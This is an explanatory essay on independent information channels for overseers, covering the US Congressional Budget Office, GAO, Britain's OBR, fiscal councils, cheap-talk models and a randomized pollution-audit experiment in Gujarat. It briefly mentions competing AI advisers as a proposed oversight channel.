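# Independent information channels for principals, from legislative budget offices to rival AI advisers

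## What is an independent information channel, and why does a principal need one?

An independent information channel is a source of information about an organization whose content that organization does not control. Legislatures set up budget and audit offices for this purpose, and a company's outside directors sometimes hire their own lawyers. More recently, researchers have proposed that competing AI systems could brief people on organizations in which other AI systems do most of the work. In each case, someone responsible for an organization would otherwise have to learn about it from the organization itself.

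For about fifty years, the United States Congress had to rely on the executive branch for budget estimates. Under the Constitution, the federal government can tax and spend only with Congress's approval. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 gave the president the job of proposing a full budget every year, along with a Bureau of the Budget (now the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB) to prepare it. Congress had no comparable capacity to produce budget figures and created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to fill the gap, according to CBO's own history. The executive's estimates tended to follow the president's wishes. Waxman (2017) writes in *This Is Why the Congressional Budget Office Was Created* that if the president liked a bill, it would cost little, and if he disliked it, it was too expensive. Joyce (2024) writes in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control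 Act at 50* that reporters and members of Congress could be skeptical of OMB's numbers, but they had "nowhere else to turn."

In this story, Congress is the *principal*, the person or body that an organization acts for and that is entitled to direct it. The executive branch is the *overseen body*, the organization whose conduct the principal wants to know about. Economists usually call the overseen body the agent, and they call the difference between what the two sides know an *information asymmetry*. Congress had good reason to think the figures were biased, but suspicion did not remove the asymmetry, because knowing that an estimate is biased is not enough to work out the right one.

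*Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) lists the ways a principal can learn about an expert's proposal. It can acquire the expertise itself, which might take years for something like tax policy, ask the body it oversees, or ask an informed third party. An independent channel is such a third party. It costs money and has its own interests, so the first question is how badly a principal does without one.

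### What a bureau can gain by knowing its own costs

The best-known pessimistic answer comes from the economist William Niskanen's 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. Most of the model already appears in his 1968 article, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*. He assumes that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget. He also assumes that the bureau makes the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a whole program for a whole budget, rather than selling its service by the unit as a shop would.

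In Niskanen's worked example, the first unit of the service is worth 200 to the public, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. With the costs he assumes, a competitive industry would produce 100 units for 10,000 and leave consumers 5,000 better off. The bureau produces 166.7 units on a budget of 19,444, which is exactly what those units are worth, so consumers gain nothing from the service. The bureau produces too much, but an auditor looking for idle staff would find none, because the whole budget is spent on the work. When demand is higher than in this example, the budget exceeds the lowest possible cost and the bureau carries what Niskanen calls "fat." He adds that an analyst looking for this fat should expect no help from the bureau, which has no reason to reveal its minimum costs or even to find out what they are.

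The 1971 version makes explicit that the bureau knows its costs and the legislature does not. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, found the rest of the setup odd because the legislature tells the bureau the most it would pay for every quantity, which no sensible buyer does, and the bureau then picks the budget, which is actually the legislature's job. So they rebuilt the model around a committee that keeps its own valuation secret and makes the final choice. The committee asks the bureau how much it would deliver at each price per unit. A bureau that wants the largest budget will then reveal its true average costs, because overstating them would mean promising less at every price and losing budget, while understating them would mean promising work it cannot pay for. The committee orders the amount that is best for the public, which is half of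 what Niskanen's bureau would produce when costs limit its output.

This is a neat way to get the truth without a second source, but it depends on what the bureau wants, and Niskanen changed his mind about that. According to Weimer's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), by 1975 Niskanen assumed that officials pursue income and perquisites, which they draw from the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of the work. Civil servants cannot take that gap home as profit, so they use it to make their lives easier. A bureau of this kind has a strong reason to hide its true costs, since revealing them would undercut next year's request. Miller and Moe concede in a footnote that such a bureau would behave like a profit-seeking contractor, and in their model a committee that conceals its demand from such a contractor gets less of the service than would be best.

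Legislatures can also monitor the bureau. Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen (1985), in *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority*, added this to the same family of models and found that even imperfect monitoring reduces the bureau's deception, whether or not the legislature conceals its demand. A risk-averse bureau chief deceives even less if he cannot predict the penalty. Weimer says the empirical evidence for Niskanen's model is mixed, and hard to interpret because every test has to assume something about how closely the legislature was watching. Niskanen's bureau is probably best treated as a limiting case of what could happen to a legislature that has no other source of information and does nothing about it.

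### Why asking the overseen body is not enough

Most overseen bodies do not lie outright, and most share much of the principal's purpose. But a model from 1982 shows why a principal cannot simply ask them and discount their answers a little, even when their bias is small and everyone knows its size.

Suppose a legislature has to set a program's funding level. The right level, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agency that runs the program knows θ, but the legislature does not. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the level it sets and θ. The agency's loss is the square of the distance between that level and θ + b, where the bias b is how much more than the right level the agency wants. Let b be 1/20.

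If the legislature believed an exact report and acted on it, the agency would do better to add 1/20 to the truth. If the legislature expected this and subtracted 1/20, the agency would add 2/20, and so on. The legislature therefore can't get an exact report. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the range of possible states splits into intervals, and the adviser in effect reports only which interval the state is in.

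*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) restates the condition that fixes the intervals. At each break between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the actions that the lower and higher reports would bring. Otherwise he would misreport when the state was near the break. In the funding example, the legislature answers each report with the midpoint of the interval, since that is its best guess. With those midpoints, the indifference condition requires each interval to be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. Three intervals fit, with the shortest length L given by L + (L + 0.2) + (L + 0.4) = 1, so L is about 0.133. A fourth would not fit, because the added lengths alone (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) would exceed 1.

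| The agency's report | The state lies between | The legislature sets |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

At the upper break, where the state is 0.467, the agency would like 0.517. This is 0.217 away from both 0.30 and 0.733, so the agency gains nothing by switching reports.

In general, N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Even two intervals don't fit if the bias is 1/4 or more, so an adviser that biased can convey nothing. The three-way report is a best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which the legislature ignores the agency and the agency, expecting this, says nothing useful.

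The intervals grow toward the top of the range, which matches ordinary experience with budget requests. When an agency says it needs very little, the legislature learns its need fairly precisely, because the statement goes against the agency's interest. When the agency says it needs a lot, its actual need could be anywhere in the upper half of the range.

The legislature's expected loss with the three-way report is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it knew nothing, so asking the agency is much better than guessing. But if the legislature let the agency set the level, the loss would be only b squared, or 0.0025. Most of the loss with the report comes from the legislature's inability to believe the agency, and little comes from the extra 1/20 that the agency wants. This is an argument for delegation when the bias is small and well known. Principals seldom know the bias that well, though,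 and a principal that hands over the decision gives up directing the organization on that point.

The model assumes *cheap talk*, advice that costs nothing to give and that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with a line of theory, begun in 1981, in which an informed party can withhold information but cannot lie. Such information is *verifiable evidence*, like a signed contract or a bank's confirmation of a balance. Penalties for lying can also keep an informant honest. In an example from Lupia and McCubbins, an informant receives 11 if the principal rejects a proposal and 19 if she accepts it, and is fined 10 for lying. He would gain 8 by talking her into a bad proposal but lose 10 to the fine, so he tells the truth. If he received 24 for acceptance instead, he would gain 13, which is more than the fine, and he would lie.

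Lupia and McCubbins describe four conditions under which a principal can learn from somebody else: the informant faces a penalty for lying, takes a visible action that requires some sacrifice, wants the same outcomes as the principal, or is likely to have his claims verified. An overseen body has little reason to create these conditions for its own reports, but a principal can try to create them for a third party.

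### Seven things to control

Whether a third party is independent of the overseen body depends on who controls seven things.

| Control over | What an overseen body could do with it |
|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Choose a sympathetic head, or dismiss one who brings bad news |
| Money | Cut the channel's budget after an unwelcome finding, or let it be known that it might |
| Access to raw records | Hand over summaries and keep the documents beneath them |
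| Choice of questions | Steer the inquiry toward whatever it does well |
| Expertise | Supply the only people who understand the subject |
| Publication | Delay the report, soften it, or keep it from the principal |
| Means of checking | Leave its own records as the only thing to compare its records with |

Having access to records is different from being able to check them. An inspector who may open every ledger in a warehouse company has access, but the company wrote everything she reads. She can check the ledgers if she may also count the boxes or ask customers what they received.

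International standards cover most of this. The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the association of national audit offices, adopted the Lima Declaration in 1977. Its central requirement is that an audit office be independent of the bodies it audits and protected against outside influence. INTOSAI's Mexico Declaration of 2007 turned this into eight principles, including security of tenure for the head of the office, unrestricted access to information, a broad mandate with full discretion in carrying it out, freedom to decide the content and timing of reports and to publish them, and financial and managerial autonomy. The principles also include a legal basis and a way of following up on recommendations, neither of which is on the list of seven. The legal basis is part of formal independence, discussed below, and follow-up concerns what the principal does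 with the information after receiving it.

The counterpart for budget offices and fiscal councils is a set of 22 principles for independent fiscal institutions, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2014. Like the Mexico Declaration, they include a clear mandate, adequate resources, access to information and open publication. They also include non-partisanship, a defined relationship with the legislature, and outside evaluation of the institution's own work. Outside evaluation is useful because a principal who cannot judge the overseen body directly may have just as much trouble judging the channel. Neither the Mexico Declaration nor the OECD list provides a way to check whether its principles are being met.

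Of the seven controls, appointment, money and publication mostly affect whether a channel will report what it knows, while records, expertise and means of checking affect whether it knows anything. An office that speaks freely but has no access to documents is about as useful to a principal as a well-informed one that is afraid to speak, and it is easier to mistake for a working independent channel.

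### Independent of whom, and in what sense

So far, independence has meant independence from the overseen body. A channel can have that without being independent of the principal, or the reverse. CBO, for example, is independent of the executive but in law quite dependent on Congress. It exists to offer an alternative to the figures of OMB and other executive agencies. By its own description, it takes its priorities from Congress, and the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint its director.

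Some dependence of this kind is desirable, since a channel that ignores the principal's questions is of little use. But principals also dislike bad news. Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office* describes how CBO's analyses of President Carter's energy plan, President Reagan's budget and President Clinton's health plan distressed political leaders of both parties. It compares CBO's survival with the fate of the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress founded shortly before CBO to advise it on science and technology and stopped funding in 1995. Principals can also apply milder pressure through their choice of questions. Joyce reports that committees and congressional leaders increasingly ask CBO questions whose answers will favor their policies.

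Independence from the principal matters most when the principal overlaps with the body it oversees. Lupia and McCubbins argue that the structure of the U.S. Congress lets ordinary legislators exert considerable control over government, while those of the British and Japanese legislatures leave most members relatively powerless. In a parliamentary system, ministers usually lead the majority party, so an office that answers to the legislature may be answering to the government it reports on.

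A channel's *actual independence*, how it works in practice, can be greater or less than its *formal independence*, what the law or charter provides. The 1974 Act gives CBO a right to information from executive agencies. But according to *House Report 118-474*, other statutes, including one that bars federal employees from releasing confidential government information, prolong discussions before CBO receives data, and the director cannot always get what an estimate needs. CBO's directors, however, have been more independent than the law ensures. The Act specifies very little about how to choose a director beyond who appoints and who recommends, so a determined majority could presumably have installed a loyalist. Yet Joyce finds that all ten directors he counts, four nominal Democrats and six nominal Republicans, kept to the idea of CBO as a neutral arbiter. He credits this partly to the Budget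 Committees, whose members saw that a weak CBO would weaken them.

### An internal auditor, a whistleblower and a newspaper

Whether an internal auditor is an independent channel depends on who the principal is, even though she is paid by the firm she examines. If a chief executive wants to know what a distant division is doing, an auditor at headquarters is independent of that division on most of the seven counts, as long as she can get its records. If the board wants to oversee management, an auditor whom the chief executive hires, and whose budget and work plan he approves, is part of the management being overseen. She comes much closer to being an independent channel if a committee of the board does those things instead. Her budget still comes from the same account, but the test of money is who decides the amount. The Lima Declaration treats government departments similarly. Under it,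 an internal audit service is subordinate to the head of its department but should be as independent as possible within that limit.

A whistleblower is an independent channel by this definition, even though the overseen body hired and trained him, pays him and can dismiss him, because management does not control what he says once he has decided to talk. He often has raw records and expertise that outsiders lack. But he comes forward when he chooses, with what he happens to have seen, and the principal cannot send him back to look at something else. Political scientists call this kind of notice a fire alarm, because it alerts the principal without the principal having to patrol. The principal learns something when an auditor examines an account and reports nothing wrong, but if no whistleblower comes forward, there may be nothing to report or the staff may be frightened. A whistleblower may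 also have a grievance or a policy to promote, and so a reason to leave out whatever does not suit it. Documents matter a great deal here, because they turn unsupported claims into evidence that somebody else can check.

The newspaper is the reverse case. Its owners appoint the editor, its readers and advertisers pay for it, and it prints what it likes, so in those respects it is as independent of the government as any institution is likely to be. But if its reporting on a ministry consists of what officials tell it at briefings, the ministry controls the records, the expertise and the means of checking, and so most of the content. The paper then only passes on the overseen body's account, and ten papers at the same briefing still amount to one source. The American press was in roughly this position on the federal budget before CBO existed, even though nobody censored the reporters. According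 to Joyce, their relationship to the budget numbers changed when they discovered that a second set existed.

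## How does a legislative budget office inform a legislature?

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) during a fight with President Nixon, who was refusing to spend money that Congress had appropriated. In Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget*, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who directed CBO from 2003 to 2005, describes the 1974 Budget Act as a plain attempt to balance the powers of the two branches. The Act set up a Budget Committee in each chamber, gave Congress a yearly process for setting spending and revenue targets, and created CBO mainly to serve the two committees. The office opened in February 1975, when the economist Alice Rivlin became its first director.

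### What the law gives the office

The U.S. Code's *§ 601. Establishment* requires congressional leaders to appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office "without regard to political affiliation." The four-year term ends on January 3 of the year before a presidential election, so the current one expires in January 2027. Either chamber can remove the director by resolution, and the statute does not require a reason.

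Congress chooses the director of the Congressional Budget Office largely by custom. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* (2019), press reports indicate that the House and Senate Budget Committees take turns recommending a candidate and that congressional leaders have followed their recommendations. Congress has sometimes been slow to choose a director. After the second director left in April 1987, two acting directors ran the office in turn for almost two years.

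The president has no part in any of this, but the executive branch holds most of the data CBO needs. Congress strengthened CBO's right to that data in September 2024. Agencies must now hand over any available material the director considers necessary, with or without a written agreement, provided CBO keeps it as confidential as the agency must. The old wording exempted material whose disclosure would break the law. A later statute can narrow the new right only if it specifically mentions the provision. The provision sets no penalty for an agency that refuses.

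CBO also gets information from outside the government. Before Congress added prescription drug coverage in 2003 to Medicare, the health program for older Americans, drug companies showed CBO, under nondisclosure agreements, which products they were developing. Holtz-Eakin says this informed the estimates enormously. CBO can compare an agency's records with information from sources like these.

### The baseline

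Almost everything CBO tells Congress about a bill is a comparison with the agency's *baseline*, a projection of federal revenue and spending over the next ten years that assumes current laws generally stay in place. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* stresses that the baseline is a benchmark for measuring proposals, not a prediction.

The difference matters when a law contains an expiry date. A tax provision enacted in 2025 lets people deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes, but the limit falls to $10,000 after 2029. CBO's baseline forecast includes that drop, however likely Congress may be to cancel it (CBO 2025). The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *A Short Primer on the Congressional Budget Office* lists several exceptions to the current-law rule. For example, the baseline assumes Congress will renew annual appropriations and certain temporary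 spending programs.

To build the baseline, CBO first forecasts growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Its analysts then separately project nearly every spending program and every part of the tax code. Outside economists comment on the forecast before publication. For example, CBO scheduled a Morgan Stanley economist to discuss the preliminary forecast at the autumn 2025 meeting of its advisers (CBO 2025).

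### One bill, from request to published estimate

Suppose a House committee wants to tighten the rules of a benefit program that will cost $100 billion over ten years under the baseline. This hypothetical bill illustrates the steps CBO follows.

While the committee's staff are still drafting, they ask CBO for a preliminary estimate. An analyst who follows the program tells them the draft would save about $6 billion. The committee had hoped for $10 billion, so the staff rewrite the eligibility rules and ask again. CBO keeps these exchanges confidential until the proposal is public, and the figures do not go through the review that a formal estimate requires.

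Once the full committee approves the bill, CBO must by law produce a formal cost estimate. The analyst estimates how many people would lose the benefit, how many would stop applying, and whether some would turn to other federal programs. She relies on published research, government statistics and people who know similar programs. If the bill also changed income taxes, she would have to take the revenue figure from the Joint Committee on Taxation, a separate congressional staff. She concludes that the program would cost $90 billion under the bill, so CBO reports a saving of $10 billion, which is called the bill's *score*.

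CBO sends the estimate to the sponsor, the Budget Committees, and the chair and senior minority member of the committee that approved the bill. Soon afterwards it posts the estimate on its website, explaining how it reached the number and describing any costs the bill would impose on states or businesses. It does not recommend passing or rejecting the bill. Holtz-Eakin credits this rule to Rivlin; the Act does not contain it.

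Models help, but Holtz-Eakin calls scoring "a judgment science." His staff once had to estimate the cost of a federal backstop for insurers against a terrorist attack of unknown size, time and place, and no model existed for that. He also says scores are mainly meant to rank proposals correctly. CBO therefore freezes the baseline once it has analyzed the president's budget and measures every later proposal against it, even if the economy has changed. Otherwise a bill scored in May could look cheaper than one scored in September for reasons unrelated to either bill. CBO made an exception in 2020, with the Budget Committees' approval, because it made no sense to score a pandemic stimulus against a baseline without a recession.

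The estimate sometimes comes too late. *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress* (Joyce 2021) cites CBO's own count of 291 formal estimates for bills that reached the floor. CBO finished 75 percent of them before the House or Senate took up the bill. Some of the rest were late because Congress would not wait for them.

Scores have influence largely because budget rules depend on them. Until at least 1990, CBO's estimates of what bills would cost state and local governments had almost no influence. CBO's *A Profile of the Congressional Budget Office* (1990) suggests that this was because they placed no limit on anybody, whereas the federal estimates determined whether committees were keeping within their budget limits. The score matters even more when a president promises not to sign a bill that adds to the deficit, as President Obama did with the Affordable Care Act.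 Joyce says that many of that law's provisions took their final form because its drafters knew how CBO would score them.

### Objections to the method

Some critics complain that outsiders cannot check CBO's work. CBO generally does not publish its models, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, and some of its data are too sensitive to release. CBO replies that it explains the basis of its estimates, posts the data behind its major reports, and releases parts of the computer code for some analyses. Joyce suspects that some critics who ask for transparency simply dislike the results. That may be true, but anyone who can't rerun an estimate has to take it partly on trust. Congress once had to trust OMB in much the same way, the main difference being that CBO has no program of its own to promote.

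CBO's scores routinely include changes in behavior, such as what farmers grow or how many people claim a benefit, so the criticism that it ignores how people respond to new laws is mostly wrong. Most scores do leave out a bill's effect on the size of the whole economy. CBO says that this effect is negligible for most bills, and that where it has estimated the effect, the budgetary consequences have generally been small compared with the direct ones. That the effect is negligible for most bills doesn't answer the criticism for a very large tax bill, which is the case critics usually have in mind. CBO sometimes includes the wider effects, in what it calls dynamic analysis.

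Critics such as libertylensecon, in *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, also warn against relying so heavily on single figures. Joyce agrees that a ten-year estimate has almost no chance of being exactly right, and CBO aims only for the middle of the likely range. But legislators need a single number to compare with a budget limit. Joyce expects that if CBO published only a range, a bill's supporters would quote the low end as its cost and opponents the high end. He suggests that CBO keep the single figure and describe the range around it more systematically.

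He is less willing to have CBO estimate benefits as well as costs, although he accepts that leaving benefits out can be misleading. A policy that helps people live longer may look expensive simply because they spend more years on Medicare. Putting a dollar value on those years would bring CBO close to recommending policies, and he thinks this would endanger its reputation for neutrality.

### How accurate are the numbers?

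Every year, CBO compares its budget projections with actual results. The latest review (CBO, 2026) covers fiscal year 2025. CBO (2025) reports the errors for 2024, and CBO also describes the unusually bad result for 2023. Each row of the table uses a projection that CBO made in the preceding spring or early summer and then adjusted for later laws.

| Fiscal year | Revenue projection | Spending projection | Deficit projection |
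|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% too high | 9% too low | Too low by 3.9% of GDP |
| 2024 | 1% too low | 6% too low | Too low by 1.1% of GDP |
| 2025 | 6% too low | 2% too low | Too high by 0.7% of GDP |

From 1985 to 2024, the office's deficit projections were off by an average of 1.1 percent of GDP, in either direction. That is more than $300 billion in today's economy, so a legislature would be wrong to treat a projection as exact.

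Much of the 2025 error came from the rule about current policy. CBO does not guess at tariffs that the president has not yet announced, so it projected $76 billion in customs duties, and the government collected $195 billion. Without customs duties, the deficit error shrinks from $214 billion to $95 billion. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) treats the revenue miss as further proof that CBO's forecasts are almost always wrong. The projection was a poor prediction of what the Treasury would collect, but CBO had described what would happen under the tariffs then in force, which the president later changed.

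CBO (2024) found that its deficit projections from 1984 to 2023 tended to be too high and grew less accurate the further ahead they looked. Where it could make the comparison, its near-term errors were about the same size as the Administration's. This suggests that an independent channel isn't necessarily more accurate across the board.

CBO (2023) compared economic forecasts going back to about 1980 using root mean square error, which weights large misses heavily, and found that about two-thirds of CBO's forecasts were more accurate than the Administration's and the rest were equally accurate. The Administration's five-year forecasts overestimated annual growth by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 for CBO and 0.1 for the average of about 50 private forecasters. The Administration's interest rate forecasts, however, were less biased than CBO's.

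All of these forecasters tended to go wrong at the same times, because recessions and oil shocks surprised everyone. Mistakes that two advisers tend to make on the same questions are *correlated errors*, and a second opinion does little to reveal them. CBO mainly protects Congress against a different error, the optimism of a government that wants its program to look affordable. CBO's 1990 profile reports that in eight of the nine years from 1982 to 1990, CBO thought the president's proposals would produce larger deficits than the Administration estimated. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* reports that OMB expected annual growth of about 3 percent, while CBO expected roughly 1.8 percent after 2026. It also notes that CBO was close to most outside forecasters.

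The historical comparison probably understates CBO's value. The Administration has known since 1975 that CBO would publish numbers alongside its own, and Joyce thinks this has kept it more honest. The comparison can't show how optimistic the Administration's forecasts would have been without CBO.

CBO's cost estimates for individual bills influence legislation more consistently than its projections of the budget and the economy, but they are harder to check, and much less is known about their accuracy. Joyce explains that CBO does not study their accuracy systematically because Congress never enacts most of the bills, and most of those it does enact change existing programs, where nobody can later separate the effect of the change from everything else. OpenTheBooks' *Scoring the Score Keepers* argues that CBO was far off on several landmark laws, including the Affordable Care Act and the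 2009 stimulus. Joyce finds little evidence of a systematic tendency to underestimate costs.

### The Clinton health plan

In 1994, Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, and President Clinton's main domestic proposal was a plan to guarantee health insurance for everyone. The Administration said that the plan would reduce deficits by almost $60 billion over six years. In February, CBO estimated that it would increase them by about $74 billion, which was unwelcome news for the Democrats.

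CBO also decided that the premiums employers would have to pay under the plan belonged in the federal budget, because the government would require them. This made the plan look like an enormous expansion of government, although it did not change what anyone would pay. In the plan's favor, CBO also expected it to bring national health spending below its projected path within about ten years.

Congress never passed the plan. Insurers and small businesses fought it hard and Democrats were divided over it, so Holtz-Eakin probably gives the estimate too much credit when he says that CBO "blew up" the proposal. Congress's treatment of CBO's director, Robert Reischauer, is better evidence of the office's position. Either chamber could have dismissed him by a simple resolution, but neither did, and he stayed until February 1995, after Republicans had taken over Congress.

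### The 2025 tax act and the choice of baseline

Congress can also leave CBO's analysis alone and use a different benchmark. It did something like this in the late 1980s, when the law set fixed deficit targets. The Budget Committees had generally used CBO's economic forecast in their budget plans, but they switched to the Administration's. CBO's 1990 profile suggests they switched because OMB now made the final decision on whether the government had met the targets, and because CBO's less optimistic assumptions would have made the targets harder to reach.

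The 2025 reconciliation act raised the same problem on a larger scale. Its main purpose was to extend the many 2017 tax cuts that were due to expire at the end of 2025. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and is about to expire. Under a current-law baseline, the tax cut ends on schedule, so a ten-year extension costs $1 trillion. Under a *current-policy* baseline, which assumes that today's tax rates continue whatever the law says, the same extension costs nothing.

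Senate Republicans chose the current-policy baseline for the expiring tax cuts. In late June 2025, CBO estimated that the Senate's bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years relative to current law, but that the same provisions would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion relative to the Senate's baseline.

The Senate could do this because CBO's estimates are only advisory. Under the Budget Act, the Budget Committees determine the figures that Congress uses to enforce its rules. The bill was moving through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority but restricts measures that would increase deficits after the ten-year period. Counting the extension as free let Republicans make the tax cuts permanent without breaking that restriction.

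Supporters of the current-policy baseline argued that keeping tax rates where they are is not a new cost, and that the current-law baseline already assumes some expiring spending programs will continue. This is a reasonable complaint about the current-law rule, but the expiry dates had made the 2017 tax law look cheaper when Congress passed it. If Congress counts an expiry date when it enacts a tax cut and ignores it at renewal, the cost of the later years never appears in any score. A current-policy baseline would be easier to defend if Congress had also used it in 2017.

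CBO kept publishing the current-law figure, which was available to any senator. After the president signed the act on July 4, CBO estimated that the final version would cost about $3.4 trillion. CBO had no power to decide which of its estimates the Senate would use.

### A forecast that the government itself uses

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which the government set up in 2010, produces the official forecast, whereas CBO's numbers compete with those of OMB. The chancellor of the exchequer, the British finance minister, bases the government's budget on the OBR's forecast. The Treasury can disagree with that forecast, but it does not normally publish a more optimistic one of its own.

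The OBR also judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal targets. Joyce says this role would be risky for CBO, because the office would move from supplying information to judging the government.

This arrangement constrains the executive directly, since ministers have to plan around somebody else's numbers. It does less for legislators who have their own proposals. The OBR examines government policy and does not cost the opposition's alternatives, whereas a member of the minority in Congress can at least ask CBO for an estimate. The OBR also depends heavily on government departments, whose officials prepare the costings of tax and spending measures. The OBR questions the costings and decides whether to endorse them.

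A government may also choose not to ask for a forecast. In September 2022, ministers announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, even though the office had offered to prepare one. A 2024 law now requires the OBR to produce its own assessment if a government announces major measures without requesting one first.

### Do fiscal councils reduce optimism?

Economists call bodies such as CBO and the OBR *fiscal councils*. Many countries have them, so researchers can test whether governments with a council produce less optimistic forecasts than those without one.

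Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, compared European governments' budget forecasts with actual results. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, especially during booms. Eurozone governments whose deficits already exceeded the European Union's limit of 3 percent of GDP were particularly likely to predict a rapid improvement that did not happen. The bias was smaller in eurozone countries where an independent institution supplied budget forecasts.

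Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, took a similar approach with more councils and also looked at whether governments kept to their fiscal rules. Countries with a council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and they complied with the rules more often.

Both studies find an association, but it is hard to tell how much of it the councils caused. A government that already takes its budget seriously is more likely to create a council and listen to it, and its forecasts would probably have been more careful than its neighbors' even without one. Comparing a country with itself before and after it creates a council controls for differences between countries that stay constant over time. But many countries created their councils after a debt crisis, when voters and lenders were also demanding more caution.

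Since 2013, European Union law has required eurozone governments to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. This should help researchers study the effect of these bodies, because some governments now have one that they might not have chosen to create. But a reluctant government may set up a weak body, with few staff and little access to data. Finding that weak bodies make no difference would not show that well-equipped ones make none.

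## Do audits report the truth, and do they change conduct?

Unlike a budget office, an audit office works after the fact. Its staff examine the overseen body's records and often visit the place where the money was spent. They can then compare, for example, a ledger with the road it describes, a kind of check that a budget office mostly lacks.

In a *financial audit*, auditors check whether the accounts accurately show what a body received, spent and owes. In a *compliance audit*, they check whether the body followed the rules that apply to it, and in a *performance audit*, they check whether its programs achieve their purpose at a reasonable cost.

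*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) describes a Brazilian road contract that would have interested all of these auditors. The town of São Francisco do Conde hired a firm to build about nine kilometers of road without a public call for bids, which is a compliance problem. The town paid R$5 million, though similar roads suggested a cost of R$1 million. The firm had receipts for the full amount, so an auditor who only matched payments to receipts might have passed the accounts. To find the overpayment, the auditor would also have had to ask what such a road should cost. The firm had no construction experience and had paid another company R$1.8 million to do the work. It had also given the mayor and his family an apartment worth R$600,000.

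### The auditor that works for Congress

The 1921 act that created the US president's budget bureau also created an audit office outside the executive departments, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single fifteen-year term. The president appoints the comptroller general with the Senate's consent, after a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates. Congress can remove a comptroller general only by impeachment or by a joint resolution that cites a cause listed in the law, such as neglect of duty. The comptroller general therefore has much stronger formal protection than the director of CBO.

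The law requires GAO to investigate how the government receives, spends and uses public money. Congress requests nearly all of GAO's work, either through committees or by statute, so the principal chooses most of the questions. Most of the work is performance auditing, but GAO also audits the government's combined financial statements every year. It has never been able to vouch for them as a whole, largely because of the Defense Department's poor bookkeeping.

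Agencies must give GAO the records it asks for. If one refuses, the comptroller general can send its head a formal demand, report the refusal to Congress and the president, and finally sue. The president or the director of OMB can block a lawsuit over certain records, including some on foreign intelligence. Agencies sometimes refuse despite this procedure. CBO has nothing comparable, and it is far smaller than GAO, which has roughly 3,500 employees and a budget of more than $800 million a year. GAO cannot order an agency to do anything, so its recommendations take effect only if the agency or Congress adopts them.

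For fiscal year 2024, GAO counted $67.5 billion in financial benefits from its work, or about $76 for every dollar it spent. Its staff record a benefit when an agency or Congress has acted on GAO's work and the action saved money, raised revenue or freed funds for other uses. They must document a link between the work and the action and take the dollar estimate from a source outside GAO, which may be the agency that acted. They then subtract the cost of the change and usually count no more than five years of savings.

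These rules make it hard for GAO to invent the size of a saving, but GAO still decides whether its work caused the saving, and Congress might have cut the program anyway. The total depends heavily on a few large items. In fiscal 2019 GAO reported $214.7 billion, more than half of it from lower spending on weapons programs. The count is decent evidence that agencies and Congress use GAO's work, but nobody can observe what the federal government would have spent without GAO.

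Researchers can do better when there are many overseen bodies and somebody can choose at random which ones get a different kind of audit.

### When the factory hires the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

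*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements, although the rules for them looked strict. Every audit team had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Industry had gone to court to get rid of the audits, complaining that the regulator did not follow up on them, while the regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use.

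The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering all 473 plants that had to submit such audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called *backchecks*, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter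 earned 35,000.

The plant therefore no longer controlled the auditor's appointment or pay, two of the seven things that determine a channel's independence. The regulator could now check the channel itself.

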